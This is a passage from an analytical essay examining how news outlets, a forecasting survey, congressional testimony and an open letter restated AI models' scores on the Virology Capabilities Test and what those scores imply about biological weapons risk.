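"ChatGPT" is the least satisfactory word in the passage, because the product has run many different models and the 94 percent figure applies only to o3. By April 2026 o3 was a year old, and newer models had outscored every expert. A reader who applied the figure to the ChatGPT of the day would have underestimated it. Old figures for AI models are often too low, although people who worry about hype tend to look for inflated ones.

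Dance was more successful at updating the evidence than the model. Soon after the VCT passage, he cited research, including a study backed by AI companies, which found that chatbots can help novices learn some lab skills but aren't particularly helpful for the range of complex tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. He then quoted Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, who compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that a do-it-yourselfer could take one apart and put it back together. Palacios was more concerned about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, added that for such people the hard part is often turning a virus into a weapon. The VCT's troubleshooting questions have little to do with that later stage.

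Dance's caveat about novices has needed some updating. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the conversations that novices had with chatbots during a 2025 laboratory trial. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. This counts against Perrigo's description of the advice as "accurate". But the advice became more accurate between the models of mid-2025 and those of 2026, so a disappointing result with the older models is weak reassurance about the newer ones.

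Outside the United States, the result reached some readers through the *Times*. The Malaysian newspaper *The Star* republished the investigation in full. In Israel, Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cut the VCT passage to one sentence, in which ChatGPT "outperformed most expert virologists on difficult laboratory-protocol questions". This wording is arguably better than the original, because "most" would still be true if the percentile were slightly wrong, and because anyone who quotes the full sentence will include the type of questions along with the result.

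Ynetnews's shorter version kept Palacios's watch and the warnings about equipment and hands-on work, but dropped the research on novices. Its readers had only the opinions of "some scientists" to weigh against the test score, while *Times* readers also had an experimental result.

### The four checks applied to the news stories

| Check | Chow (*Time*, online) | Requiroso (eWeek) | The New York Times | Ynetnews |
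|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question format | Mostly: a sample question, but raw scores without the marking rule | Mostly: describes questions and images, but invents four categories and omits the marking | Yes: "difficult questions" about lab protocols | Yes: "laboratory-protocol questions" |
| Comparison made | Partly: raw scores and experts' own fields, but no matched result | Mostly: matched specialties and internet access, but not that experts worked alone | Partly: 94% of experts, without their specialties or the model | Partly: "most" experts, without their specialties or the model |
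| Answers, not lab work | No: "actually conduct virology lab work" | No: "laboratory tasks" in the headline and opening | Yes: adds research on novices doing lab tasks | Mostly: stresses hands-on work, but omits that research |
| Limits on weapons inferences | No: bad actors "can now" use models to create viruses | Barely: treats independent AI virologists as hypothetical | Yes | Yes |

These stories were chosen as examples, so they show that each distortion occurred but not how common it was. The two later stories do better on the last two checks, but two pairs of articles can't establish that coverage improved, especially when one story in the second pair retells the other. To measure that, somebody would have to collect the coverage systematically and code it, as Sumner and colleagues did for health news. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of the VCT's coverage.

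### Other evidence in the autumn of 2026

By September 2026, writers who wanted to alarm or inform the public about AI and biology had newer material than a benchmark from the previous year. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, an Axios article, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported that Anthropic had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. They quoted Anthropic's statement that the cases were evidence of significant dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern", and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

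The fourth check covers this kind of limit on inference, though the evidence here is different. The VCT measured how well models answer questions, and Anthropic's cases show that people with worrying affiliations are asking models questions, but neither can establish that anyone has made something dangerous with a model's help.

Bettelheim and Owens also cited an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Seventy percent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines people who see the danger today with people who only expect it. In the same article, Inglesby called for the government to review the most powerful models, much as he had in *Time* 17 months earlier.

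Steph Guerra's opinion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), drew another new argument from viruses that scientists had designed with AI. It called for layered defenses before the capabilities behind AI-enabled bioweapons become "undeniably advanced". In Japan, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives rise to biological weapons", 2026) led with an experiment in which drug-discovery software generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Its summary also noted that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

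In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, Kaelber (2026) wrote that AI tools are already "superior to experts at certain design and engineering tasks". Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, was referring chiefly to specialized software for designing biological molecules, not to chatbots that explain why a dish of cells has died. Readers who remember the 2025 VCT headlines could easily mistake his statement for another report of the same finding.

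Kaelber supported the point by citing progress in using AI to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. The share of designs that work in experiments rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. At the earlier rate, one person would achieve little in a year, while at the later rate a small team can make progress cheaply. Because the success rate comes from experiments, it avoids the main weakness of the VCT as evidence about lab work, but it covers a narrower task. Kaelber wrote that these tools cannot invent entirely new viruses and that their users still need physical supplies. He criticized both the people who predict a civilization-ending supervirus and the biologists who dismiss the risk.

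### Knowledge, advice and hands

Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist who writes a popular public health newsletter, tried to sort the claims for general readers in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She wrote that AI can lower barriers to knowledge and speed up tasks such as reviewing the literature, predicting how proteins fold and designing experiments. But she said people still have to grow, modify and handle pathogens in a lab, and will for the foreseeable future. In her view, the Anthropic cases involved faster access to knowledge and did not remove the need for that lab work.

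Jetelina then asked how much of the barrier to creating dangerous pathogens is knowledge, and how much is wet lab skill, access to equipment and the time needed for repeated attempts. She listed this among the things nobody knows, which is fair, and added that AI mainly helps with knowledge.

The VCT doesn't fit neatly into Jetelina's division. Recognizing from a photograph why cells have come loose takes more than book knowledge, but it is not the manual skill of keeping them attached. Good advice at that point might save a researcher several failed attempts, so a model would be helping with repeated attempts as well as with knowledge. Experiments would have to show whether this happens in practice. Still, a reader who concludes from her article that AI offers information while humans keep the practical know-how would miss what the VCT was designed to test.

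The gap is wider in *Artificial Intelligence and Virology*, a commentary by Traverse, Ozonoff and colleagues that the American Society for Virology published. They argue that AI will speed up selected analytic tasks but not replace scientific expertise. Most of their examples involve large datasets. AI has helped to analyze viral genomes, forecast which coronavirus variants would dominate and predict protein structures, but it has struggled where surveillance is patchy or inconsistent. They warn that a model that does well on a carefully prepared dataset may do badly under messier conditions.

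That warning applies to the VCT, where experts had already written up each problem and chosen the picture. But Traverse and colleagues don't mention the VCT, even though their references run to April 2026, a year after its release, and SecureBio had recruited question writers at the society's annual meeting. They state that AI will not substitute for biological judgment "in the next decades", but offer no evidence for that time span. The obvious objection is that models outscored most virologists on the VCT, which tests a form of biological judgment. They could have answered it, perhaps by distinguishing diagnosing a described problem from noticing one. The commentary is a useful guide to AI in genomics and surveillance, but it is not a reply to the headlines of 2025.

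Some of SecureBio's own scientists think that commentators have put too much trust in the difficulty of lab work. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) say the year's media coverage, including the *Times* investigation, revived the debate over whether AI can help people cause harm with biology. Drawing on about 60 years of combined lab experience, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only foundational skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. If they are right, Palacios's watch is the wrong comparison for at least some threats, because an attacker could choose something much easier to build. Their argument doesn't support the headline claim that AI beat virologists in the lab, because it depends on how little skill an attacker needs, and a contest between models and experts isn't designed to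 measure that.

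## The forecast of a fivefold rise in epidemic risk

Hendrycks and Hiscott had claimed that AI raises biorisk by "orders of magnitude" without estimating the rise. In July 2025, *Time* reported a smaller, more precise figure in *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. The figure came from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions on public questions and studies how to improve them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reported how likely respondents thought a large epidemic was, and how likely they thought it would be if AI reached certain levels of performance, but nobody had observed a change in risk.

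### Whom the institute asked, and what

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, before SecureBio published the VCT. The respondents were 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In its summary memo, with the same title as the paper, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 27 of the experts knew both biosecurity and wet lab biology, and the rest knew one or the other. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology labs and researchers at think tanks, and 78 percent had a doctorate.

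The institute asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. In a later survey, it explained that "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. If the first survey used the term in the same way, part of every estimate reflects the risk of accidents rather than weapons.

Respondents first gave an unconditional forecast, which was their estimate as things stood. They then gave conditional forecasts, which assume that something else has happened. A commuter might put the chance of a late train tomorrow at 5 percent, and at 25 percent if it snows. The second number doesn't measure how likely snow is, and she could be wrong about how well the railway copes with it.

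The institute asked its respondents about 13 scenarios for AI capabilities. In the scenario that made headlines, AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT in an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. In others, AI has enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The institute also asked how much safeguards would reduce the risk in those cases.

| What the experts assumed | Median forecast for 2028 | Chances in 1,000 |
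|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% | 3 |
| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% | 15 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12.5 |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% | 4 |

The memo has no separate figures for the superforecasters, whose results the institute called similar.

The last row includes two kinds of safeguards: AI companies protect their models against jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse), and the law requires companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. In its fuller description, the institute also assumes that frontier models stay proprietary, so that nobody can download them and remove the protections. That assumption looks weaker now that freely downloadable models score more than twice the expert average on the VCT's text questions.

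*Time* reported that the safeguards could bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent, right after describing a rise to 1.5 percent. The 0.4 percent figure comes from the influenza scenario, in which the risk fell from 1.25 percent. The institute's published summary gives no estimate of how much the same safeguards would reduce the risk if AI had matched the virologists.

### Five times a small number

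A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent is fivefold, so the headline's arithmetic is correct, but the increase is 1.2 percentage points. An expert who held both median views would still see a 98.5 percent chance of no such epidemic in 2028, even after AI had matched the best team. The same headline could describe a rise from 10 to 50 percent, which would call for a very different response.

Annual risks this small can still matter. If the risk stayed at 0.3 percent a year for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, it would be about 14 percent. Since such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. These calculations apply a one-year forecast to other years. The respondents didn't do that, though *Time* did something similar when it described the 0.3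 percent as the risk "in any given year".

The magazine also changed the event from an epidemic to a pandemic. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people in one country would count in the survey, but few people would call it a pandemic. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, used the word "epidemic" when *Time* interviewed him.

A larger problem is that the opening sentence attributed the possible fivefold rise to recent progress in AI and measured it against the risk "just a year ago". Both of the experts' numbers were about 2028, one of them with an added assumption about AI. The experts had not compared 2025 with 2024. Perrigo's version in the print edition of July 28 kept the comparison with a year ago but shortened the online story's "a study of top experts' predictions" to "a study of top experts", which could mean that the experts had studied the risk itself.

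### From individual virologists to a team

*Time* applied the conditional forecast to "today's AI", which assumed that the condition had been met. It told readers that respondents had considered AI matching "a team of experts", then cited SecureBio's April result that leading models outperform PhD-level virologists. "In other words," the story continued, AI could now do what forecasters had warned about.

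The April result doesn't establish that, because SecureBio compared the models with virologists working alone, and a team can do much better than any of its members. Suppose that three virologists each get 22 percent of the questions right, that their successes are independent, and that the team always recognizes a correct answer when one of them has it. The team would then score about 53 percent, so a model with o3's 44 percent would beat each virologist but lose to the team. Real colleagues overlap in what they know and sometimes talk each other out of the right answer, so a real team should expect to score less than 53 percent, but it could still score well above 22 percent.

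*Time* reached the right conclusion but used the wrong comparison, and the institute had better evidence. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers saw how much weight respondents put on this threshold and ran a separate baselining study with SecureBio. They concluded that o3 could match a group of top-performing virologists. The condition therefore seems to have been met about a year earlier than the scenario supposed.

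The confirmation was not independent, because SecureBio built the VCT and helped to run the team comparison, and its scientist Seth Donoughe worked on both the test and the survey. *Time* disclosed his two roles and dramatized the fact that the forecasters hadn't known he was already testing AI systems for the capability they were asked to imagine. This was useful, because they couldn't adjust their answers to fit results they hadn't seen.

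Perrigo's newsletter of the same day loosened the condition further, describing it in one paragraph as AI that could "reliably give advice on how to build a bioweapon" and in the next as AI able to provide "human-level virology advice". If the experts had been asked about reliable weapons advice, a fivefold increase would be unsurprising, but SecureBio's April result would not have shown that the condition was met. The newsletter also said the models outperformed virologists at troubleshooting tasks "in the lab", repeating the mistake in one of *Time*'s April headlines.

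### A forecast overtaken by its own condition

Even with the condition met, nobody can simply replace 0.3 percent with 1.5. The median respondent had expected AI to reach the team threshold only after 2030. People asked to imagine an event happening years earlier than they expect may also imagine faster AI progress generally, models that can plan a whole project, and less time for governments to prepare. Their 1.5 percent would then estimate the risk under all those conditions, with the test score serving only as a sign that the conditions were present.

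When the score came out in 2025, a respondent could reasonably have raised her forecast to 1.5 percent, as she had said she would. She could also reasonably have kept it near 0.3 percent, having decided that if o3 could match the virologists, matching them was easier than she had thought. The institute had specified early 2026, which should have kept respondents from picturing the AI of the 2030s, but they could still have treated an early success as a sign of wider progress in AI.

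There is some sign of this in the answers. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus would contribute far more directly to an attack than excelling on a written test. Yet the median risk was slightly lower in the influenza scenario, at 1.25 percent, than in the VCT scenario. The difference may well be noise, but if respondents had been thinking closely about what each capability would allow people to do, they should have given the influenza scenario a much higher risk. Several other capabilities produced rises of about the same size, so many respondents may have been expressing a general view that AI this advanced is dangerous.

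The multiple depends on the baseline, because an unconditional forecast already includes some chance that the condition will come true. An expert might hold both median views, putting the risk at 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI matches the team in time, and think AI has a 10 percent chance of doing so. That possibility contributes 0.15 percentage points to her overall forecast. The remaining 0.15 comes from the 90 percent chance that AI falls short, which implies a risk of about 0.17 percent in that case. If AI matched the team, she would consider an epidemic five times as likely as she does now, and nine times as likely as if AI had fallen short.

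### Behind the medians

*Time* attributed the figures to "the average survey respondent", but they are medians, the middle answers when the answers are put in order. The median can rise fivefold without a typical expert predicting a fivefold rise. Here is an example with five invented experts, with risks given as chances in 1,000.

| Expert | Without the condition | With the condition | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
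| A | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| C | 3 | 15 | 5 times |
| D | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| E | 20 | 20 | None |

The median goes from 3 to 15, as in the survey, although only one of the five multiplied her estimate by five and two didn't change theirs at all. The mean of the same answers rises from 7.2 to 11, a factor of about 1.5. The real answers may have been much more uniform than these, but the two medians alone don't show whether they were.

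The median estimate in the institute's later survey was again 0.3 percent, but this was hardly a consensus. A quarter of respondents put the risk at or below 0.005 percent, or one chance in 20,000, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and that 46 of them, or 3 percent, finished the survey. The institute had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People willing to spend that long on a survey about AI and biological risk are more likely than their colleagues to find the subject important, so the post recommends not changing one's mind much because of the results. One reply objected instead that virologists tend to be poor judges of AI. Most respondents missed the date by five years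 or more, which supports that objection.

### Belief about a test, and evidence for it

Suppose a company develops a blood test, and researchers ask 46 cardiologists how much more likely a heart attack would be in a patient who tested positive. The median answer is five times more likely. This shows what cardiologists expect of the test, and they may be right. But to find out whether the test predicts heart attacks, researchers would have to follow patients who took it rather than ask more cardiologists.

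The 1.5 percent figure likewise records what people believed a high VCT score would indicate, so it can't independently confirm that the VCT measures risk. If a writer cites the VCT to show that AI is dangerous and then the survey to show that the VCT matters, the survey adds opinions about the VCT rather than a second piece of evidence. Epidemics of this kind are so rare that a follow-up study like those done in medicine is unlikely. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is largely about how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

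The researchers didn't present the figures as precise. According to *Time*, they argued that the results as a whole point in an ominous direction even if the individual numbers deserve some doubt, and Rosenberg said only that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk". *Time* warned that rare events are hard to forecast and that the respondents had misjudged the pace of AI. But governments have to decide on DNA screening before an epidemic supplies the data, and an organized collection of expert guesses is better than one official's hunch. The respondents also named a worrying threshold before they knew that AI would cross it, so it is harder for them to dismiss it afterwards. The survey's most practical result may be that the experts thought the available safeguards would undo most of the increase in risk.

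### What forecasters thought later

The institute told *Time* that it planned to question the same experts again. The closest study it has published surveyed a differently composed panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that a nonprofit called Active Site approached the institute in August 2025 about a trial that gave novices laboratory tasks, some with chatbots and some with only the internet. The panel forecast the trial's results and the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028.

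By then AI had matched the virologists, and the institute had announced it. If the earlier conditional forecast had still held, the new unconditional one should have been near 1.5 percent. It was 0.3 percent, even though the definition of the event was now slightly broader and included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The panels differed, and some members may not have heard about the VCT, so the lower forecast doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it does mean that a few months after the headline, "experts predict" a fivefold increase was already a doubtful description of what forecasters thought.

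In the trial, about 5 percent of novices with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with the panel's median forecast of 27 percent. Virologists overestimated the most, with a median forecast of 40 percent. Together with the first survey, this suggests that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work.

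Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. Under that assumption, the median estimate was 0.7 percent. It reached 1.3 percent only with an assumed success rate of 50 percent.

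A hypothetical fivefold improvement in novices' actual lab performance roughly doubled the forecast, while a hypothetical score on a written test had multiplied it by five in the earlier survey. The two surveys had different respondents, and the second group had just seen disappointing results from chatbots. But lab performance is much closer to the danger than a test score, and it is hard to see why it should count for less. The most likely explanation is that the first group read more into the VCT than people would after seeing how loosely answers and lab work were connected in the trial. The second group expected slow progress in the lab, with a median forecast that 7 percent of AI-assisted novices would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

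The Forecasting Research Institute has since started collecting forecasts from AI models, which can update them as often as the news changes. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that covers human-caused epidemics and other dangers. The dashboard pairs unconditional forecasts with ones that assume faster AI progress, measured by an index of many benchmarks instead of a single virology test. In September 2026, the models' forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when they assumed faster progress. This figure doesn't correct the fivefold one, because it concerns a different event and a milder assumption. The institute published the starting forecast, 0.47 percent, so readers can work out that the increase was about 0.2 percentage points.

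## Testimony, letters and bills before legislatures

SecureBio counted Congress among the VCT's audiences. Mueller and Donoughe wrote in their review of 2025 that the test was "referenced throughout" a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology. Lawmakers can order agencies and companies to act, so a misleading restatement could do more damage in Congress than in a newspaper. The hearing's written record contains a fairly careful restatement of the result, but it is only one sentence long.

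### The hearing of December 17, 2025

The committee's Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations held the hearing, titled "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology". The witnesses included Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Matthew McKnight of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* also lists James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, and Fiona Havers, who used to lead a federal network tracking hospital admissions for respiratory viruses. These four were apparently the whole panel. If so, nobody from SecureBio or the Center for AI Safety testified, and the subcommittee heard about the test secondhand.

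In written testimony, Pannu (2025) named the VCT once in the text, on the third of 13 pages, and once in the references. The senior Democrats did not mention it in their prepared opening statements. Clarke (2025), the ranking member of the subcommittee, spoke mostly about measles, vaccines and health insurance, and mentioned AI as a possible creator of viruses. Pallone (2025), the ranking member of the full committee, had "very real concerns" about bad actors using AI to develop bioweapons, but asked why Republicans would hold a hearing on "hypothetical future threats from AI" and none on current health threats. The VCT would have been an obvious but partial reply to "hypothetical", because the test scores were real but their effect on the threat was unknown.

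*O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, a press release from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican majority, contains remarks by the chairman, John Joyce, and excerpts from three exchanges with witnesses. Neither the remarks nor the excerpts mention the test.

A witness certainly cited the VCT. The claim that it came up "throughout" the hearing depends on SecureBio's own account, and the written statements and the committee's chosen highlights do little to support it. Such records leave out most of what people say at a hearing, though, so members may well have discussed the test during questions.

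### How Pannu described the result

Pannu wrote that the VCT "specifically assesses virology knowledge", including "fundamental, tacit, and visual knowledge", and that it "shows that some LLMs now outperform expert virologists". Her "some" is safer than the "virtually every AI model" in *Time*. She presented this as a test result and did not claim that LLMs outperform virologists in the lab. By mentioning tacit and visual knowledge, she also told members that the questions went beyond textbook facts.

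Pannu didn't tell the members that the questions were about troubleshooting, or that the virologists worked alone and answered questions in their own specialties. A member could have read the sentence as describing a difficult general virology exam, on which a virologist might do badly when asked about viruses outside their specialty. That reading would make the result seem less impressive than it was.

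Her next paragraph makes this misreading more likely. She begins it by observing that models will need to "move beyond simple recall and towards complex reasoning" to help further with research. Because this comes straight after the VCT, it seems to class the VCT as a test of recall, though SecureBio designed it not to be one. Pannu then presents reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, as a separate development that is less far along. But o3, the model that outscored 94 percent of the experts, is a reasoning model.

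The surrounding paragraphs gave members something that most news stories lacked, a set of other results to compare with the headline one. Pannu described each as it stood in December 2025:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pannu's account of the results |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions that resist web search | Latest models exceed experts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology knowledge, including tacit and visual knowledge | Some models outperform expert virologists |
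| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions in more than 100 disciplines | Models below experts, but much improved in two years |
| LAB-Bench | Practical research tasks, such as reading figures and searching databases | Steady improvement |
| BioLLMBench | Bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer | Near the top on knowledge, weaker on multi-step work |
| BixBench | Whole analyses that an AI agent carries out by itself | Far from an autonomous colleague |
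| ABC-Bench | Tasks such as running lab robots and designing DNA fragments | Top models outperform most experts |

A member who read all of this would have learned that beating experts on one test doesn't mean beating them at biology. ABC-Bench is an exception to the pattern of models knowing a lot but doing little. In that test, models wrote instructions for laboratory equipment, and Pannu reported that the code could run in a real lab, which is closer to physical work than anything in the VCT. ABC-Bench is also SecureBio's, though Pannu's text doesn't mention this. Both results in which models beat specialists at something like lab practice therefore came from the same organization.

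### The separate passage on misuse

Three pages later, after a long section on the benefits of AI for detecting outbreaks and making medicines, Pannu turned to risk. She wrote that, "as described above", language models can provide accurate biology information, and that some of it could help a bad actor such as a terrorist group carry out an attack. She didn't name the VCT again, and "as described above" refers to the benchmarks in general, so the test is only part of the support for her argument.

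Pannu's testimony is much more cautious than the AI Frontiers commentary, which put the test result and the lower barriers to bioweapons into one sentence. Her phrase "could potentially" allows that the information may make no difference. She also told the subcommittee that current models answer many biology questions but refuse requests about designing, testing or spreading a weapon. Stories about the VCT could easily have mentioned these safeguards.

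"Accurate" is a generous word if it is meant to cover the VCT, on which o3 got more than half of the questions wrong.

Pannu was less careful about uplift. She defined it as information of this kind enabling an attack, and then wrote that in biosecurity, uplift "increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack". She built the worrying result into the definition, but when researchers measure uplift, they can find none. They can also find uplift that doesn't increase the number of capable people. If a chatbot raises a beginner's chance of keeping a dish of cells alive for a week from 10 percent to 20, for example, the uplift is real, but the beginner still can't do the work reliably.

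Pannu's 32 references include no trial in which novices used a chatbot in a laboratory. Her source on uplift was a paper from GovAI, a research group on AI governance, about converting capability evaluations into risk assessments. A careful aide might have seen from the title alone that a test score is not yet an estimate of risk.

### What her five recommendations rest on

Pannu gave most of her attention to biological AI models, whose risks she called "relatively neglected" compared with those from chatbots. Scientists train these models on data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and use them to predict how biological molecules behave or to design new ones. The VCT did not test these models, and most of Pannu's advice to Congress concerns them or the supply of DNA.

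| Recommendation | Main reason in the testimony | Does it need the VCT? |
|---|---|---|
| Let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, define which biological AI models pose risks to society | Developers often release such models without basic safety assessments | No |
| Fund CAISI to track chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots with benchmarks and evaluations | Rapid but uneven progress across many tests | No, but the VCT is part of the evidence |
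| Have the White House science office set rules for access to sensitive biological data | People could train models on the most dangerous pathogen data | No |
| Make sure that reform of federal biosafety rules covers AI-designed agents and toxins | Current rules assume that a researcher chooses each genetic change | No |
| Pass a law on gene synthesis, the making of DNA to order | Screening by manufacturers is voluntary | No |

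Only the second recommendation draws on results like the VCT's, and it doesn't depend on them. If the virologists had beaten every model, Congress would still have had reason to pay someone to watch for that to change. The uneven results in Pannu's survey may be a better argument for the recommendation, because members can't tell from one test which abilities are advancing. Pannu also explained it less than her other recommendations. When she discussed evaluations at length, she praised CAISI for already testing chatbots with their developers and asked Congress to extend that work to biological AI models.

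SecureBio won a research contract from CAISI in 2025 and could benefit from more money for CAISI's evaluations. Pannu does not work for SecureBio, and the contract gives no reason to doubt her testimony. But when SecureBio reported its own influence on Congress, it was describing a hearing at which a witness asked for more of the kind of work SecureBio sells.

Pannu supported the gene synthesis proposal by citing the role of DNA suppliers, the gaps in voluntary screening and a federal deadline that had passed. She didn't cite the VCT. Someone who trusts the test could still argue that the proposal depends on it indirectly. If chatbots give more people the know-how to work with viruses, it becomes more important to stop them from getting the physical materials, at what Pannu called the "digital-to-physical barrier".

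### The letter of June 2026

The indirect argument did appear six months later, in an open letter urging Congress to require companies to screen DNA orders. Screening means checking whether the DNA matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organized the letter and published it late on June 3, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which reprinted the text.

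The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives of DNA companies, and former national security officials. Diggans signed, as did Tom Inglesby, who directs the center where Pannu works and had commented on the VCT in *Time*. Ben Mueller of SecureBio added his name later, as did several working virologists.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), in the version on the foundation's site, states that AI systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures", and that they do so "in their own domains of expertise". The signatories didn't name the VCT or give a reference, but the description fits it closely. The words "on questions about" make clear that the models answered questions, which *Time*'s phrase about problem-solving in wet labs did not.

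The present tense was also safer than it would have been a year earlier. By June 2026, two models had outscored every virologist who had taken the test, so the signatories no longer needed to write "most virologists". "AI systems" is still vague, because a reader can't tell whether it means every chatbot or only the best few. Like nearly everyone else, the signatories also didn't mention that the experts could not consult colleagues.

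Unusually, the signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", though they added that "the trend is hard to dispute". They didn't describe the evidence, but they probably had in mind the contrast between chatbots' high test scores and the weak lab results of novices who used them. They then wrote of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode, which is clearly a prediction.

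Part of that prediction goes beyond what the VCT measures. The signatories assumed that a lack of knowledge is what has kept bad actors from getting biological weapons. A lack of equipment, money, patience or motive could also explain why there have been so few attacks, and a test of troubleshooting advice can't show how much each has mattered. If knowledge has mattered less than the signatories assumed, making it easier to get would be less alarming.

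The signatories wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", because scientists and governments had recognized the problem for decades. DNA companies had set up a consortium for voluntary safeguards in 2009, long before chatbots could answer questions about cell culture. The signatories used the comparison with virologists to urge Congress to act quickly, but the basic reason for screening is that a determined person might order something dangerous through the mail.

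The range of signatories may help explain the restraint. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and is a well-known skeptic of claims about AI, signed the same text as Sam Altman of OpenAI. The organizers didn't need a sentence saying that AI lowers the barrier to bioweapons today, and it would have been harder for such a group to agree on one.

| Check | Pannu's written testimony | June 2026 letter |
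|---|---|---|
| Question format | Partly: a benchmark of knowledge, without the troubleshooting questions | Yes: "questions about" laboratory procedures |
| Comparison made | Partly: "some" models and expert virologists, without matched specialties | Mostly: the experts' own fields, but not that they worked alone |
| Answers, not lab work | Mostly: describes knowledge, and treats wet-lab work elsewhere | Yes |
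| Limits on weapons inferences | Mostly: a separate, hedged passage, weakened by the definition of uplift | Yes: "genuinely mixed" evidence |

The letter covers the subject in only two sentences, but does so better than every news story examined earlier. Both documents also omit the raw scores, so neither needed an explanation of why experts got only 22 percent of the questions right.

### What reached the next reader

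Newspapers tended to repeat the claim that AI beat virologists without its qualifications. Testimony, letters and bills in Congress often left out the claim as well and included only the request for action.

Pannu's benchmarks were already missing from the press release on the December hearing. In it, Representative Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, asks her which parts of a presidential order on biological research would stop the threats under discussion, and what else Congress should do. She replies that Congress could make gene synthesis screening mandatory and could ask the White House for overdue policies. Because Fulcher asked for remedies, her answer doesn't mention the benchmarks. The committee's staff then chose which exchanges to publish. All three feature Republican members, and two are about McKnight's technology for detecting biological threats.

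Written testimony gives a witness more control. Pannu could put a strong result next to weaker ones, leave misuse for a later section and cite a source for nearly every benchmark. Readers can check her claims, though this is slightly harder for the VCT than for some of the other tests, because her reference leads to the test's website, while those for Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench lead to papers. She also gave no score or percentile, so readers had to look up how far ahead the models were. Members who only listened to her answers or read the press release would have learned her views on DNA orders but missed her evidence about chatbots.

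The June letter was also quoted without its evidence. On June 24, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, about the safety of AI and synthetic DNA. Ossoff (2026) accurately quoted the signatories' line about a "real possibility" that knowledge barriers would erode, but left out two points that came before it: the comparison with virologists that prompted the prediction, and the admission that the evidence is mixed.

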